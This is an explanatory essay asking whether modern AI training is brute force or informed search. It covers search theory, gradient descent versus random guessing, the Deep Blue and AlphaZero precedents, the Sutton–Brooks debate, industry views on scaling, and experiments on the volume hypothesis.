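# Is modern AI training brute force or informed search?

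## What the question asks and who takes which side

An artificial intelligence (AI) model gets its abilities through training. A modern model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The largest models have up to trillions of them. Engineers choose the network's structure and training data. A computer then repeatedly runs the data through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Training the leading models takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the cost has tended to grow with each generation.

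Some people think AI companies advance by brute force, spending more and more on computing power for trial and error until something works. Others think training is informed search, in which calculation, experiment and design experience narrow down where to look. Both terms come from computer science, where they have fairly exact meanings.

### Blind and informed search

Suppose a program has to find the shortest route between two junctions in a city whose streets form a regular grid, and the destination is ten blocks due east of the start. A blind search uses only the street map. It examines every junction one block from the start, then every junction two blocks away, and so on in all directions. It examines all 181 junctions that are nearer than the destination before it gets there.

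An informed search adds one piece of knowledge, an estimate of the remaining distance. At each step the program picks the junction with the smallest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to go. A first step west, north or south raises that sum from ten to twelve, so the program heads straight east and examines ten junctions before it arrives. Both programs return the same route.

Brute force, in the strict sense, is search that tries many candidates with little or no guidance about which are promising. In informed search, knowledge or feedback from earlier tries steers the choice of what to try next. Guidance comes in degrees. For example, if a route-finding program relies on the estimated distance to its destination, a river without a bridge can make that estimate misleading for a while, and the program has to look at many more junctions. Guidance is also separate from the amount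 of calculation, since an informed search across a continent can take more calculation than a blind search of a village. The amount a company spends therefore doesn't show which kind of search it is using.

### How training works

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, averaged over the text. If the model gives the right piece a probability of one quarter, the loss is about 1.39, and it falls to about 0.69 if the probability is one half.

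Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce the loss. The computer calculates which small change to every weight would reduce the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats. In a toy model with a single weight w and a loss of (w − 3)², the slope of the loss at w = 0 is −6, so the loss falls as w rises. Each step multiplies the slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and so on towards 3. A real network has billions of such slopes, and the computer calculates them all together.

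Large language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, described the field's other techniques as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining produces. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model makes attempts, a grader scores each one, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that models increasingly practise on tasks with clear right answers, such as coding or mathematical proof, where a program can do the grading. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) used figures released by OpenAI to compare two of its models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o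 had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and Lorica attributed much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

The training recipe is everything researchers settle before a run: the architecture (the network's internal layout), the mix of data, the optimizer (the exact rule for updating weights), the schedule and the other settings. A hyperparameter is a setting that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate. Compute is the amount of calculation a run uses, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The final training run is the one that produces the released model. Research compute is all the compute a company uses to develop models, including experiments and data generation.

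A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. In its simplest form it reads

L = E + kC^(−γ)

where L is the loss and C the compute. E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable, and k and γ are positive numbers that researchers fit to the results of actual runs, often small ones, in order to forecast larger ones. If γ were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11 per cent of the gap between L and E.

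Such a formula describes one recipe, and a better recipe changes the numbers in it. Researchers express the improvement as a compute-efficiency gain, which is how many times less compute the new method needs to match the old method's result. For some methods, called scale-dependent innovations, the gain depends on the size of the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrated this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that sends each piece of text through only part of the network. The design might cut compute by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

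Loss can therefore fall for two reasons, more compute or a better recipe, and a graph of loss against time does not show how much each contributed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out material from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Believers in brute force and believers in ideas could each cite this acceleration as evidence.

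### Three levels of the question

The question "Is it brute force?" can be about a single training run, a laboratory's work, or the field's history.

Within one training run, the search is over settings of the weights, and the question is how gradient descent or reinforcement learning gets from a random starting point to a useful model. In a laboratory, the search is over training recipes. Researchers, with growing help from AI systems, run experiments to find better ones, and may do so by testing hypotheses or by trying things until one works. Over the field's history, the question is how much progress came from new ideas and how much from the growth of compute.

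The question can have different answers at different levels. A person could consistently hold that gradient descent is highly informed, that the search for training recipes is closer to tinkering, and that cheaper hardware mattered more than either over the decades. Some of the public disagreement is between people who are thinking of different levels.

### The precedent of chess

Chess went through the same argument a generation earlier. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5. The company's own history, *Deep Blue*, puts the machine's speed at 200 million positions a second and credits "brute force computing power". It also records that Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4–2 the year before. Between the matches the team improved its endgame databases, wrote a stronger evaluation function (the formula that rates how good a position is)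 and hired more grandmasters as advisers. So the standard example of brute force contained a good deal of human chess knowledge. Programs of this family also use alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that provably cannot change the decision, so Deep Blue's search was not strictly blind.

Twenty years later the AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero, which started with only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how a neural network replaced the hand-built evaluation. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate v of the final result. The search favors moves that look probable and valuable and that it has not yet visited often. The network's output guides the search, as the estimate of remaining distance does in the route problem.

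AlphaZero therefore needed to examine far fewer positions than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million in the 2017 paper, and 60,000 to roughly 60 million in the later account by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), *AlphaZero*. The ratio is about one to a thousand in both, and in the 2018 match AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six. According to the 2018 account, a human grandmaster considers some hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and conventional engines tens of millions. These counts don't measure the amount of calculation, because AlphaZero has to run a neural network on each position and the two programs played on different hardware. In the 2018 match, Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores, and AlphaZero ran on the same number plus four specialised chips.

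The guidance also had a price. AlphaZero's network began with random weights and learned from games against itself, by gradient descent on the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the game's actual result, z, which is −1, 0 or 1. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π, the moves that the search favoured after looking ahead, and the third keeps the weights θ small. In the 2017 experiment, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the network, whereas the finished program played on four. Training for chess took about nine hours, according to the 2018 account. If that run also used 5,000 chips to generate games, the self-play alone took 45,000 chip-hours, compared with about 12 for three hours of play on four chips.

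Much of the compute had moved from playing the game to training. Once AlphaZero had learned which moves to examine, it gained more from additional compute. In the 2017 tests, its strength rose faster with thinking time than Stockfish's did. Chess doesn't support the idea that guidance and computing power are alternatives.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

The text most often cited on the side of compute is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because the cost of computation keeps falling. He argued that far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a research project takes, but researchers plan as if their computing power will stay the same. On that assumption, the way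 to get better results is to build in what people know about the subject.

Sutton describes a recurring pattern in AI research. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term and satisfies them, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach. He sees this pattern in chess and Go, where efforts to avoid search by using human understanding proved irrelevant once search worked at scale. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

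Sutton's essay praises search and learning, the two general methods that keep improving as computation grows, though readers often take it as praise of brute force. The phrase "brute force" appears only once, in quotation marks, as what the losing chess researchers said about Deep Blue. Sutton grants that using human knowledge and using computation need not conflict, but says that in practice they do, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other. His approach still needs ideas, because he wants researchers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", and someone has to invent those.

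About a week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that AI still needed as much human ingenuity as before, but in different places. His main example was the convolutional network, which was behind the success of image labelling. People designed its front end to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. He argued that a network that had to learn this from data would take many orders of magnitude more computation to train. People also assemble and label the training sets, design a suitable architecture and training regime for most problems, and develop special chips to run the result. He called it "sleight of hand" to ignore all this work, and asked that people count all the resources a solution uses, including human effort and electricity.

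Sutton and Brooks disagree less about the facts than about how much human design matters. Sutton lists convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" among the few notions that modern vision systems keep. He treats them as a small remnant, while Brooks considers them central. The way to decide is to remove the designed parts and measure how much accuracy the system loses or how much more compute it needs. Brooks's forecast was weaker. He said that large-scale training, which only very large companies could already afford, was "not a sustainable model" for progress. Companies have kept scaling in the seven years since, and Transformer found little hard evidence in 2026 that scaling would soon stop working.

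### Positions since 2024

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued for the importance of compute with a thought experiment that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. Karpathy recalled that around 2011 the bottleneck was better ideas, and if someone had offered him a computer ten times bigger, "I'm not sure what I would have even used it for". He said this changed with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which got better at a wide range of tasks simply by being bigger, so better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity". He would now know exactly what to do with the bigger computer and would then ask for more, though he added that this might not hold forever.

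Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, went further in February 2026. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, the "Big Blob of Compute", which says that cleverness and new techniques matter little. From memory, he listed seven things that do matter: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two matters of numerical stability. Somebody has to get several of these right, so even this strong statement leaves room for informed design.

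Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies loved scaling, he said, because adding data and compute to a known recipe was a low-risk investment with a known kind of return. With compute now so large, he doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything, and so "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". The Decoder (2025) reported his later clarification that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. His position is compatible with Karpathy's view that a bigger computer makes models better, because Sutskever doubts only that it would make them different in kind.

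Sutskever described the earlier age of research as one of trying this and that until something interesting happened, which is closer to trial and error than to testing hypotheses. A return to research would therefore not necessarily bring back informed search.

Among commentators, Kellblog's *The Brute-Force Era of AI (and What Comes After)* states the brute-force side most plainly. It argues that progress comes less from new ideas than from applying massive data and compute to existing architectures, and that "we are getting more, not different". It exempts the running of finished models, where designs such as mixture of experts save calculation, but holds that "training remains brute force". However, the post uses "brute force" to mean large, which leaves open whether the search is guided. Mixture of experts also saves compute in training, which is why Davidson uses it as an example of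 a training innovation.

Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* takes the opposite view. It credits Sutton on scaling but argues that limits on energy and data will make further progress depend on "algorithmic cleverness, not just brute force". It says human insight has shifted from encoding intelligence to steering systems that learn, which is close to what Brooks had argued. A reader, Brent Buckner, objected in a comment that calling for better learning algorithms does not refute Sutton. He was right, since Sutton asked for better general learning methods.

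Other researchers want a different approach altogether. Transformer quotes Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). It also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who sees a roughly even chance that one or two big ideas are still needed. Sutton is also in this group, although supporters of scaling like to cite him. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people, and he considers synthetic data "a big mistake".

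### What would count as evidence

Within a single training run, the brute-force view implies that gradient descent has no great advantage over guessing. Making random changes to the weights and keeping the ones that help should then reach a similar loss with a similar amount of compute. If training is informed search, guessing should do much worse, and the gap should widen as the number of weights grows. The brute-force side has a stronger case in reinforcement learning, because the model does make attempts and may get only a single score for a long one. But pretraining has already shaped those attempts, so the question there is whether they are anything like random.

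If AI training is brute force, randomly chosen training recipes should do about as well as those chosen by experts or guided methods, given enough tries. Large runs should also fail often, since nobody could know beforehand which would work. If training is informed search, guided methods should need fewer tries, and small experiments should predict the results of large runs.

The test for the field as a whole is to train one model with an old recipe and today's compute, and another with today's recipe and the old compute. The first should come close to current models if compute drove progress, and the second should far outperform the old recipe at the same compute if ideas did. The results are harder to interpret when an innovation's benefit depends on scale. In Davidson's hypothetical numbers, the same idea would seem to add almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP but would help as much as a fourfold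 increase in compute at 10^25 FLOP.

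## What theory says about gradients and random guessing

Mathematics alone settles part of the dispute about single training runs. Gradient descent and random guessing get different amounts of information from each calculation, and on a simple enough loss surface, a short derivation shows how much that difference matters.

### How backpropagation gets every slope at once

A toy network with two weights multiplies its input x by w₁ to get h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get a prediction p. The loss is (p − y)², where y is the right answer. Let x = 1, y = 5, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. The forward pass, which computes the prediction and its loss, gives h = 2, p = 6 and a loss of 1.

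Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the slopes, then works backwards from the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to p is 2(p − y) = 2. Since p = w₂h, the slope for w₂ is 2 × 2 = 4 and the slope for h is 2 × 3 = 6. Since h = w₁x, the slope for w₁ is 6 × 1 = 6. One backward pass gives the slopes for both weights without testing any changes to them. A random guess would require a forward pass and give only one number, the loss at the guessed weights.

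Without backpropagation, the obvious way to find the slope of the loss for each weight is to nudge the weights one at a time and measure how the loss changes. That takes d + 1 forward passes for d weights, or about a billion passes for a model with a billion weights. Backpropagation takes far less computation. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and for each multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs about two of the same size, one to compute the slopes for the weights and one to carry the slopes back to the previous layer. Computing the loss and all its slopes therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, however many weights there are.

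Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, give the general theorem. If a program computes a function from a fixed set of elementary operations, a second program can compute the function and all its slopes with at most a constant multiple of the original computation. The constant doesn't depend on the number of inputs, though it isn't always three. The second program needs more memory, because its backward pass uses the intermediate values from the forward pass.

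### One step along the gradient and one at random

Suppose there is a limit, L, on how fast the slopes can change as the weights move. (L here stands for curvature, not for the loss.) If g is the gradient, the list of all the slopes, then a change v in the weights raises the loss by at most

g·v + (L/2)|v|²

The first term is the change that the slopes predict, and the second is the most that curvature can add. A step against the gradient, v = −ηg with learning rate η, lowers the loss by at least η|g|² − (L/2)η²|g|². This guaranteed decrease is largest when η = 1/L, where it equals |g|²/(2L).

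A random search instead picks a direction u of length one at random and measures the slope along it, s = g·u, by testing a tiny step. The best step along u has length |s|/L and lowers the loss by at least s²/2L. For any d directions at right angles to one another, the squared slopes add up to |g|², by Pythagoras's theorem. If those directions are oriented at random, each squared slope has the same average, so s² averages |g|²/d. The guaranteed gain therefore averages |g|²/2Ld, which is 1/d of the gain guaranteed by the gradient step.

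In a model with a billion weights, a random direction is typically within about 0.002 degrees of a right angle to the gradient, and the average gain from a random step is a billionth of the gain from a gradient step. A gradient step takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Matching it would take about a billion random steps at two forward passes each, or nearly 700 million times as much computation.

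The simplest kind of trial and error makes a random change of fixed length and keeps it if the loss falls, without measuring the slope. On a surface with curvature L in every direction, a change of the best fixed length gains about two-fifths as much as a best-sized random step. But it takes one forward pass instead of two, so the comparison hardly changes.

Redrawing all the weights on every try is much worse, because nothing carries over from one try to the next. If a task only required each of 100 weights to have the right sign, about one try in 10^30 would succeed. The odds are better for real networks, because many different weight settings work equally well.

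### Whether a cleverer guesser could catch up

A searcher that learned from its earlier tries might make up the disadvantage over a whole run. Most theorems on this concern convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima. Starting at distance R from the minimum, gradient descent gets within ε of the lowest value in a number of steps proportional to LR²/ε, and d does not appear in that formula. Gasnikov and colleagues report that Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny published a proof in 2017 that a random-direction method can do the same with about d times as many evaluations.

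Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied noisy evaluations, which are closer to training on samples of data. After k steps, the error of a gradient method shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. With d parameters, the error of a method that uses only pairs of function values shrinks in proportion to √(d/k), so it needs about d times as many steps to reach the same error. They also proved that no method restricted to such pairs can do better by more than a constant or logarithmic factor.

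Noise-free evaluations were a harder case, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits and a single answer could in principle carry a great deal of information. Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* that the factor d remains for smooth convex functions at moderate accuracy, even if the method gets exact values, chooses its queries at random and has unlimited computing power between them. At very high accuracy, the number of evaluations needed for quadratic functions levels off at around d², because (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 values are enough to identify such a function completely. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) has a similar result for convex functions with kinks.

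All these lower bounds describe the worst case. Every guesser fails on some function in the class, but a particular function may be much easier.

### When only a few directions matter

The derivation assumed that the loss might curve sharply in every direction. A random step goes almost entirely sideways, which raises the loss on such a surface, so the step has to be tiny. If the loss hardly curves in most directions, the sideways movement is harmless and the step can be longer.

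Add up the upward curvatures in all d directions and divide by L, the largest that any of them can be. Call the result r, the effective dimension. If a model has a billion weights but its loss curves in only 100 directions, each with curvature L, then r is 100. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, show that a random step of suitable size then gains on average about

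|g|²/2L(r + 2)

In the example, the handicap against a gradient step falls from a billion to 102. The result doesn't require a convex function. There is also a proof that, over a wide range of cases, no randomised method can improve on this dependence on r by more than a constant factor.

The random choice of directions is essential here, because a method that follows a fixed plan needs about d evaluations to discover each new direction, even when r is small. In one synthetic test with 100,000 weights and an effective dimension of 4, the random method reached its target after 38 evaluations. Nudging the weights one by one, which is the most exhaustive form of brute force, took 600,001.

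### Evidence from pretrained models

Fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task, seems to require moving the weights in only a few directions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, replaced the full set of weights with a much shorter list of adjustable numbers, each of which moves many weights together. For common pretrained models, they found that a short list could work as well as the full set. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained only 13 numbers to bring a model with 8 billion weights to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Those numbers occupy 26 bytes, far too little to store arithmetic, so the model must have learned it in pretraining. The result depended on reinforcement learning,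 as training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

Low effective dimension is about curvature, so it is not quite the same as a short list of sufficient numbers. The evidence on curvature began with *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), which introduced a method called MeZO. MeZO estimates the slope in a random direction from two forward passes, and saves a great deal of memory by not running backpropagation. Classical theory implied that it would be hopelessly slow on a large model. But according to *FZOO* (2025), such methods usually need tens of times more steps than standard training, far less than a factor of a billion.

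The MeZO analysis explained this by assuming that the total curvature near each point of the run is a small multiple of the largest curvature in any one direction. Gasnikov and colleagues still call this property, low effective dimension, a hypothesis about why MeZO works. Peng and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, by measuring the local curvature while MeZO fine-tuned the model. Their upper estimate of the effective dimension stayed below 15,000. This strongly supports the hypothesis, although 15,000 is still far above the tens that *FZOO* reports. Either the true value is well below the upper estimate or something else also helps MeZO.

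Further evidence comes from evolution strategies, which test many random perturbations of the weights and then move the model by an average of the perturbations, weighted by how well each perturbed model scored. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) notes that earlier work used 10,000 or more perturbations per step for models with millions of weights or fewer. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 billion weights using 30 perturbations per step. They split the update into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. If the score changes linearly with the weights, the part at right angles is √((d − 1)/N) times as long as the part along the gradient, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of perturbations. With 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, this ratio is about 15,000. The models improve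 anyway, which suggests that the score barely changes in most directions over the length of an update.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same geometry. It argues that random directions in so large a space are almost perpendicular to any useful one, which makes direct search "ineffective and unstable" for large language models. But the angle alone doesn't determine whether direct search works, because the handicap of r + 2 already accounts for it. *Hyper-ES* instead searches a small space built from directions known to reduce the loss, which also depends on a few directions being enough.

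Evolution strategies, which average scored perturbations, are also a form of informed search, though they measure the gradient poorly. If Z is a random direction whose coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one, then (g·Z)Z averages to the gradient g. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that with small enough perturbations, the method's update converges to the gradient as the number of weights grows.

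Nearly all of this evidence comes from models already pretrained with gradient descent. *Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests that pretraining leaves a model in a broad basin of low loss, where a few directions account for most of the improvement on a new task. Low effective dimension in that basin is not evidence that random guessing could have done the pretraining.

### Whether gradient descent also finds better networks

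Gradient descent may differ from random guessing in which weights it finds, as well as in speed. A large network can usually fit its training data with many different weight settings, but only some of them generalise, meaning that they also do well on new data. The usual explanation for why training succeeds is that gradient descent tends towards those settings.

Under the volume hypothesis, networks can generalise without gradient descent, because randomly drawn weights that fit the training data will probably also generalise. Guess and check, which redraws all the weights until a setting fits, should then produce networks as good as trained ones, and gradient descent would only be faster. Small experiments with randomly guessed weights have produced evidence both for and against the hypothesis.

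Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a version of the hypothesis for networks that sort inputs into two classes. They assume that some "teacher" network labels every input correctly. Let p be the probability that a network with random weights computes the same function as the teacher. A randomly drawn network that fits N training examples then has an error below ε on new data, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

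N > (−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε

The proof first notes that guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws, because by then it will probably have drawn the teacher's own function. A network with a true error of ε or more fits all N examples with probability at most e^(−εN). Among 1/p draws, the expected number of such networks that fit every example is therefore at most e^(−εN)/p, which is tiny once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε.

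The theorem is useful only if p is not too small, and p is not tiny because many weight settings compute the same function. A wide network can copy a narrow teacher by setting the outgoing weights of its spare neurons to zero, and the incoming weights of those neurons can then take any value. A simple function therefore corresponds to a great many weight settings, so weights drawn uniformly at random are more likely to compute simple functions.

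Suppose that copying the teacher fixes 1,000 weights, each with 16 possible values, and leaves the others free. Then −ln p is about 2,773. For an error below 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 56,000 examples. That number is modest, but the limit on the number of guesses, 1/p, has 1,205 digits, so guess and check may be useless in practice even where the volume hypothesis is true.

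### Wide networks and deep networks

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that whether a network needs gradient descent to generalise can depend on its shape. They studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries. This is possible only because the table has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. In one experiment, the table had 25 entries and a single pattern, and the network got 15 measurements. The network is a product of weight matrices, sometimes with a non-linear function in between. Its depth is the number of matrices and its width is their inner size.

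Guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. With normally distributed weights, its advantage over such a draw shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. This happens because the entries of the table produced by a very wide network with random weights become independent, so fitting the measured entries well doesn't help predict the others. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small random weights does recover the table when the network has two layers and no non-linear function, and the measurements are suitable, so in that case gradient descent improves the quality of the solution as well as the speed of finding it.

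Depth has the opposite effect. The probability that guess and check fits the data but fails to generalise falls in inverse proportion to depth. This is because the theorem assumes that the true table has rank one, and a product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one. Deep random networks therefore tend to produce the right kind of table even before they are checked against the data.

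Alexander and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the width theorem. It keeps the required closeness of fit fixed as the width grows, so it doesn't rule out that guess and check would work under a stricter requirement. It also doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem, which requires more examples as the guessed network gets wider, though the number rises slowly in some designs. If the width keeps growing while the amount of data stays fixed, the 2024 theorem's guarantee eventually stops applying too.

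In both studies, guessing generalises when the functions that random weights tend to produce resemble the function the task needs. People design the architecture, which determines what those functions are. If the volume hypothesis held for large models, it would support Brooks's emphasis on human design more than the view that training is brute force.

### What no-free-lunch theorems imply

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the no-free-lunch theorems. They showed that any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning losses to a finite set of candidates. This can seem to prove that no search method beats random guessing.

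If each of three candidates has a loss of 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of losses. Once a method has seen the losses of two candidates, the third candidate's loss is 0 in exactly half of the remaining assignments, whatever the first two were. No rule for choosing what to try next can help, because the losses already seen give no information about the others.

Gradient descent therefore has no advantage without some assumption about the loss. The derivation above assumed that the curvature is at most L, which ties the loss at one point to the loss nearby. The result doesn't imply that gradient descent and guessing are equal on real networks, because the loss of a neural network has patterns that almost all of the assignments in the average lack.

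Wolpert proved a similar result for learning. No learning method does better than chance on unseen examples when its performance is averaged over every possible way of labelling them. Buzaglo and colleagues avoid this result by assuming a narrow teacher. The very wide networks of Alexander and colleagues come close to meeting Wolpert's condition because their random weights make the unmeasured entries independent of the measured ones. Guess and check falls to chance on these networks, as Wolpert's result predicts.

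### Where real networks leave the theory

Real loss surfaces break several of these assumptions. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its slope jumps at zero, so no finite L covers the whole surface. Gasnikov and colleagues describe later work showing that training by backpropagation still converges despite these jumps. However, the exact comparison of |g|²/2L with |g|²/2Ld no longer holds.

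The loss of a neural network is not convex either. The theorems of Peng and colleagues still apply, but they only guarantee reaching a point where the slopes are small, which could be a plateau with a high loss. They don't explain why gradient descent so often reaches a low loss in large networks.

The gap is wider for generalisation. Buzaglo and colleagues assume a teacher network that is always right, but no network can always predict the next word. They can extend their argument to imperfect teachers, but applying the formula would require knowing how narrow a network can be and still model text well.

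## Experiments that replace gradient descent with guessing

Researchers have replaced gradient descent with random guessing at two stages of training. In small networks, they guess all the weights from scratch, and in pretrained language models, they guess changes to the existing weights.

### Guess and check on small networks

In *Loss landscape is all you need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tried guess and check on a version of LeNet, an early image-recognition network, that had a little over 10,000 weights. The network had to sort pictures into two classes, such as two handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Their program redrew every weight at random between −1 and 1 until the network labeled all the training pictures correctly. They then measured how well the resulting networks labeled 10,000 new pictures.

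The training sets had between 2 and 32 pictures. A network of this size can fit them all and still misclassify every one of the 10,000 test pictures. But the guessed networks did about as well on the test as networks trained by gradient descent, and much better than linear models. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the volume hypothesis holds when data are scarce.

The experiments had to use such small training sets because guessing takes so much computation. With two classes, random labeling gets all n pictures right with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is one try in 65,536 for 16 pictures and one in 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes and 600 pictures, it would succeed about once in 10^600 tries. Random networks don't behave exactly like random labels, but the number of tries they need also grows exponentially with the number of examples.

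The finding of equal performance also applies only to networks with similar losses, because Chiang and colleagues compared no others. Networks that label every training picture correctly can still differ in loss, since some separate the classes more clearly than others. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that gradient descent would do much better without this restriction, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

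Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the equal performance to a poor starting point for gradient descent. They collected 2,000 networks from each method that fit the same 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. When gradient descent started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 experiment, its networks averaged 83.6 per cent on the test, and the guessed networks averaged 82.8 per cent. Weights that large produce large outputs, so once a network gets all 16 pictures right, the slopes almost vanish and training stalls. From the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent. The guessed networks didn't improve, because shrinking all the weights in a layer doesn't change which class these networks choose.

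Peleg and Hein also took networks that guessing had found, which already fit the training pictures perfectly, and trained them further with gradient descent. Test accuracy rose in almost every case. Networks that generalise well must therefore be a small fraction of the networks that fit, at least with so few examples.

Peleg and Hein varied the width and depth of three kinds of network to find out what causes the difference. They attributed an effect to the architecture if it appeared in guessed and trained networks alike, and to gradient descent if it appeared only in trained ones. Widening the networks improved the trained ones but left the guessed ones about the same, and guesses fit the training pictures as often as before. Deeper networks did worse under guessing, and the same or worse under gradient descent. They therefore attributed the benefit of width to gradient descent and the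 harm from depth to the architecture. They expected depth to help with more data, as it does in practice, but guessing takes too much computation to check this.

The result for depth is the opposite of what Alexander and colleagues proved for matrix factorisation. Deep random networks suit that task before any training, but they probably have no such advantage in telling digits apart.

### Estimating what guessing would find

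Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, which makes the number of possible networks finite. They estimated how many of these networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, which let them reach 600 training pictures and ten classes without making 10^600 guesses.

Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate g of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and raises the estimate for a combination with each visit. It accepts a move with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if that ratio is above one, so the walk moves away from common combinations and towards rare ones, such as those with perfect training accuracy. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are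 close to the true proportions. The most common test accuracy among networks with perfect training accuracy is then the one that guess and check would most likely produce.

With 30 training pictures, this figure was 21 to 30 percentage points below the accuracy of gradient descent, depending on the network and dataset. With 600 pictures, the gap was 5 to 14 points. Pakman and colleagues infer that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture contributes more as the amount of data grows. This would explain why Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for gradient descent while an earlier physics-style study with more data found little or none.

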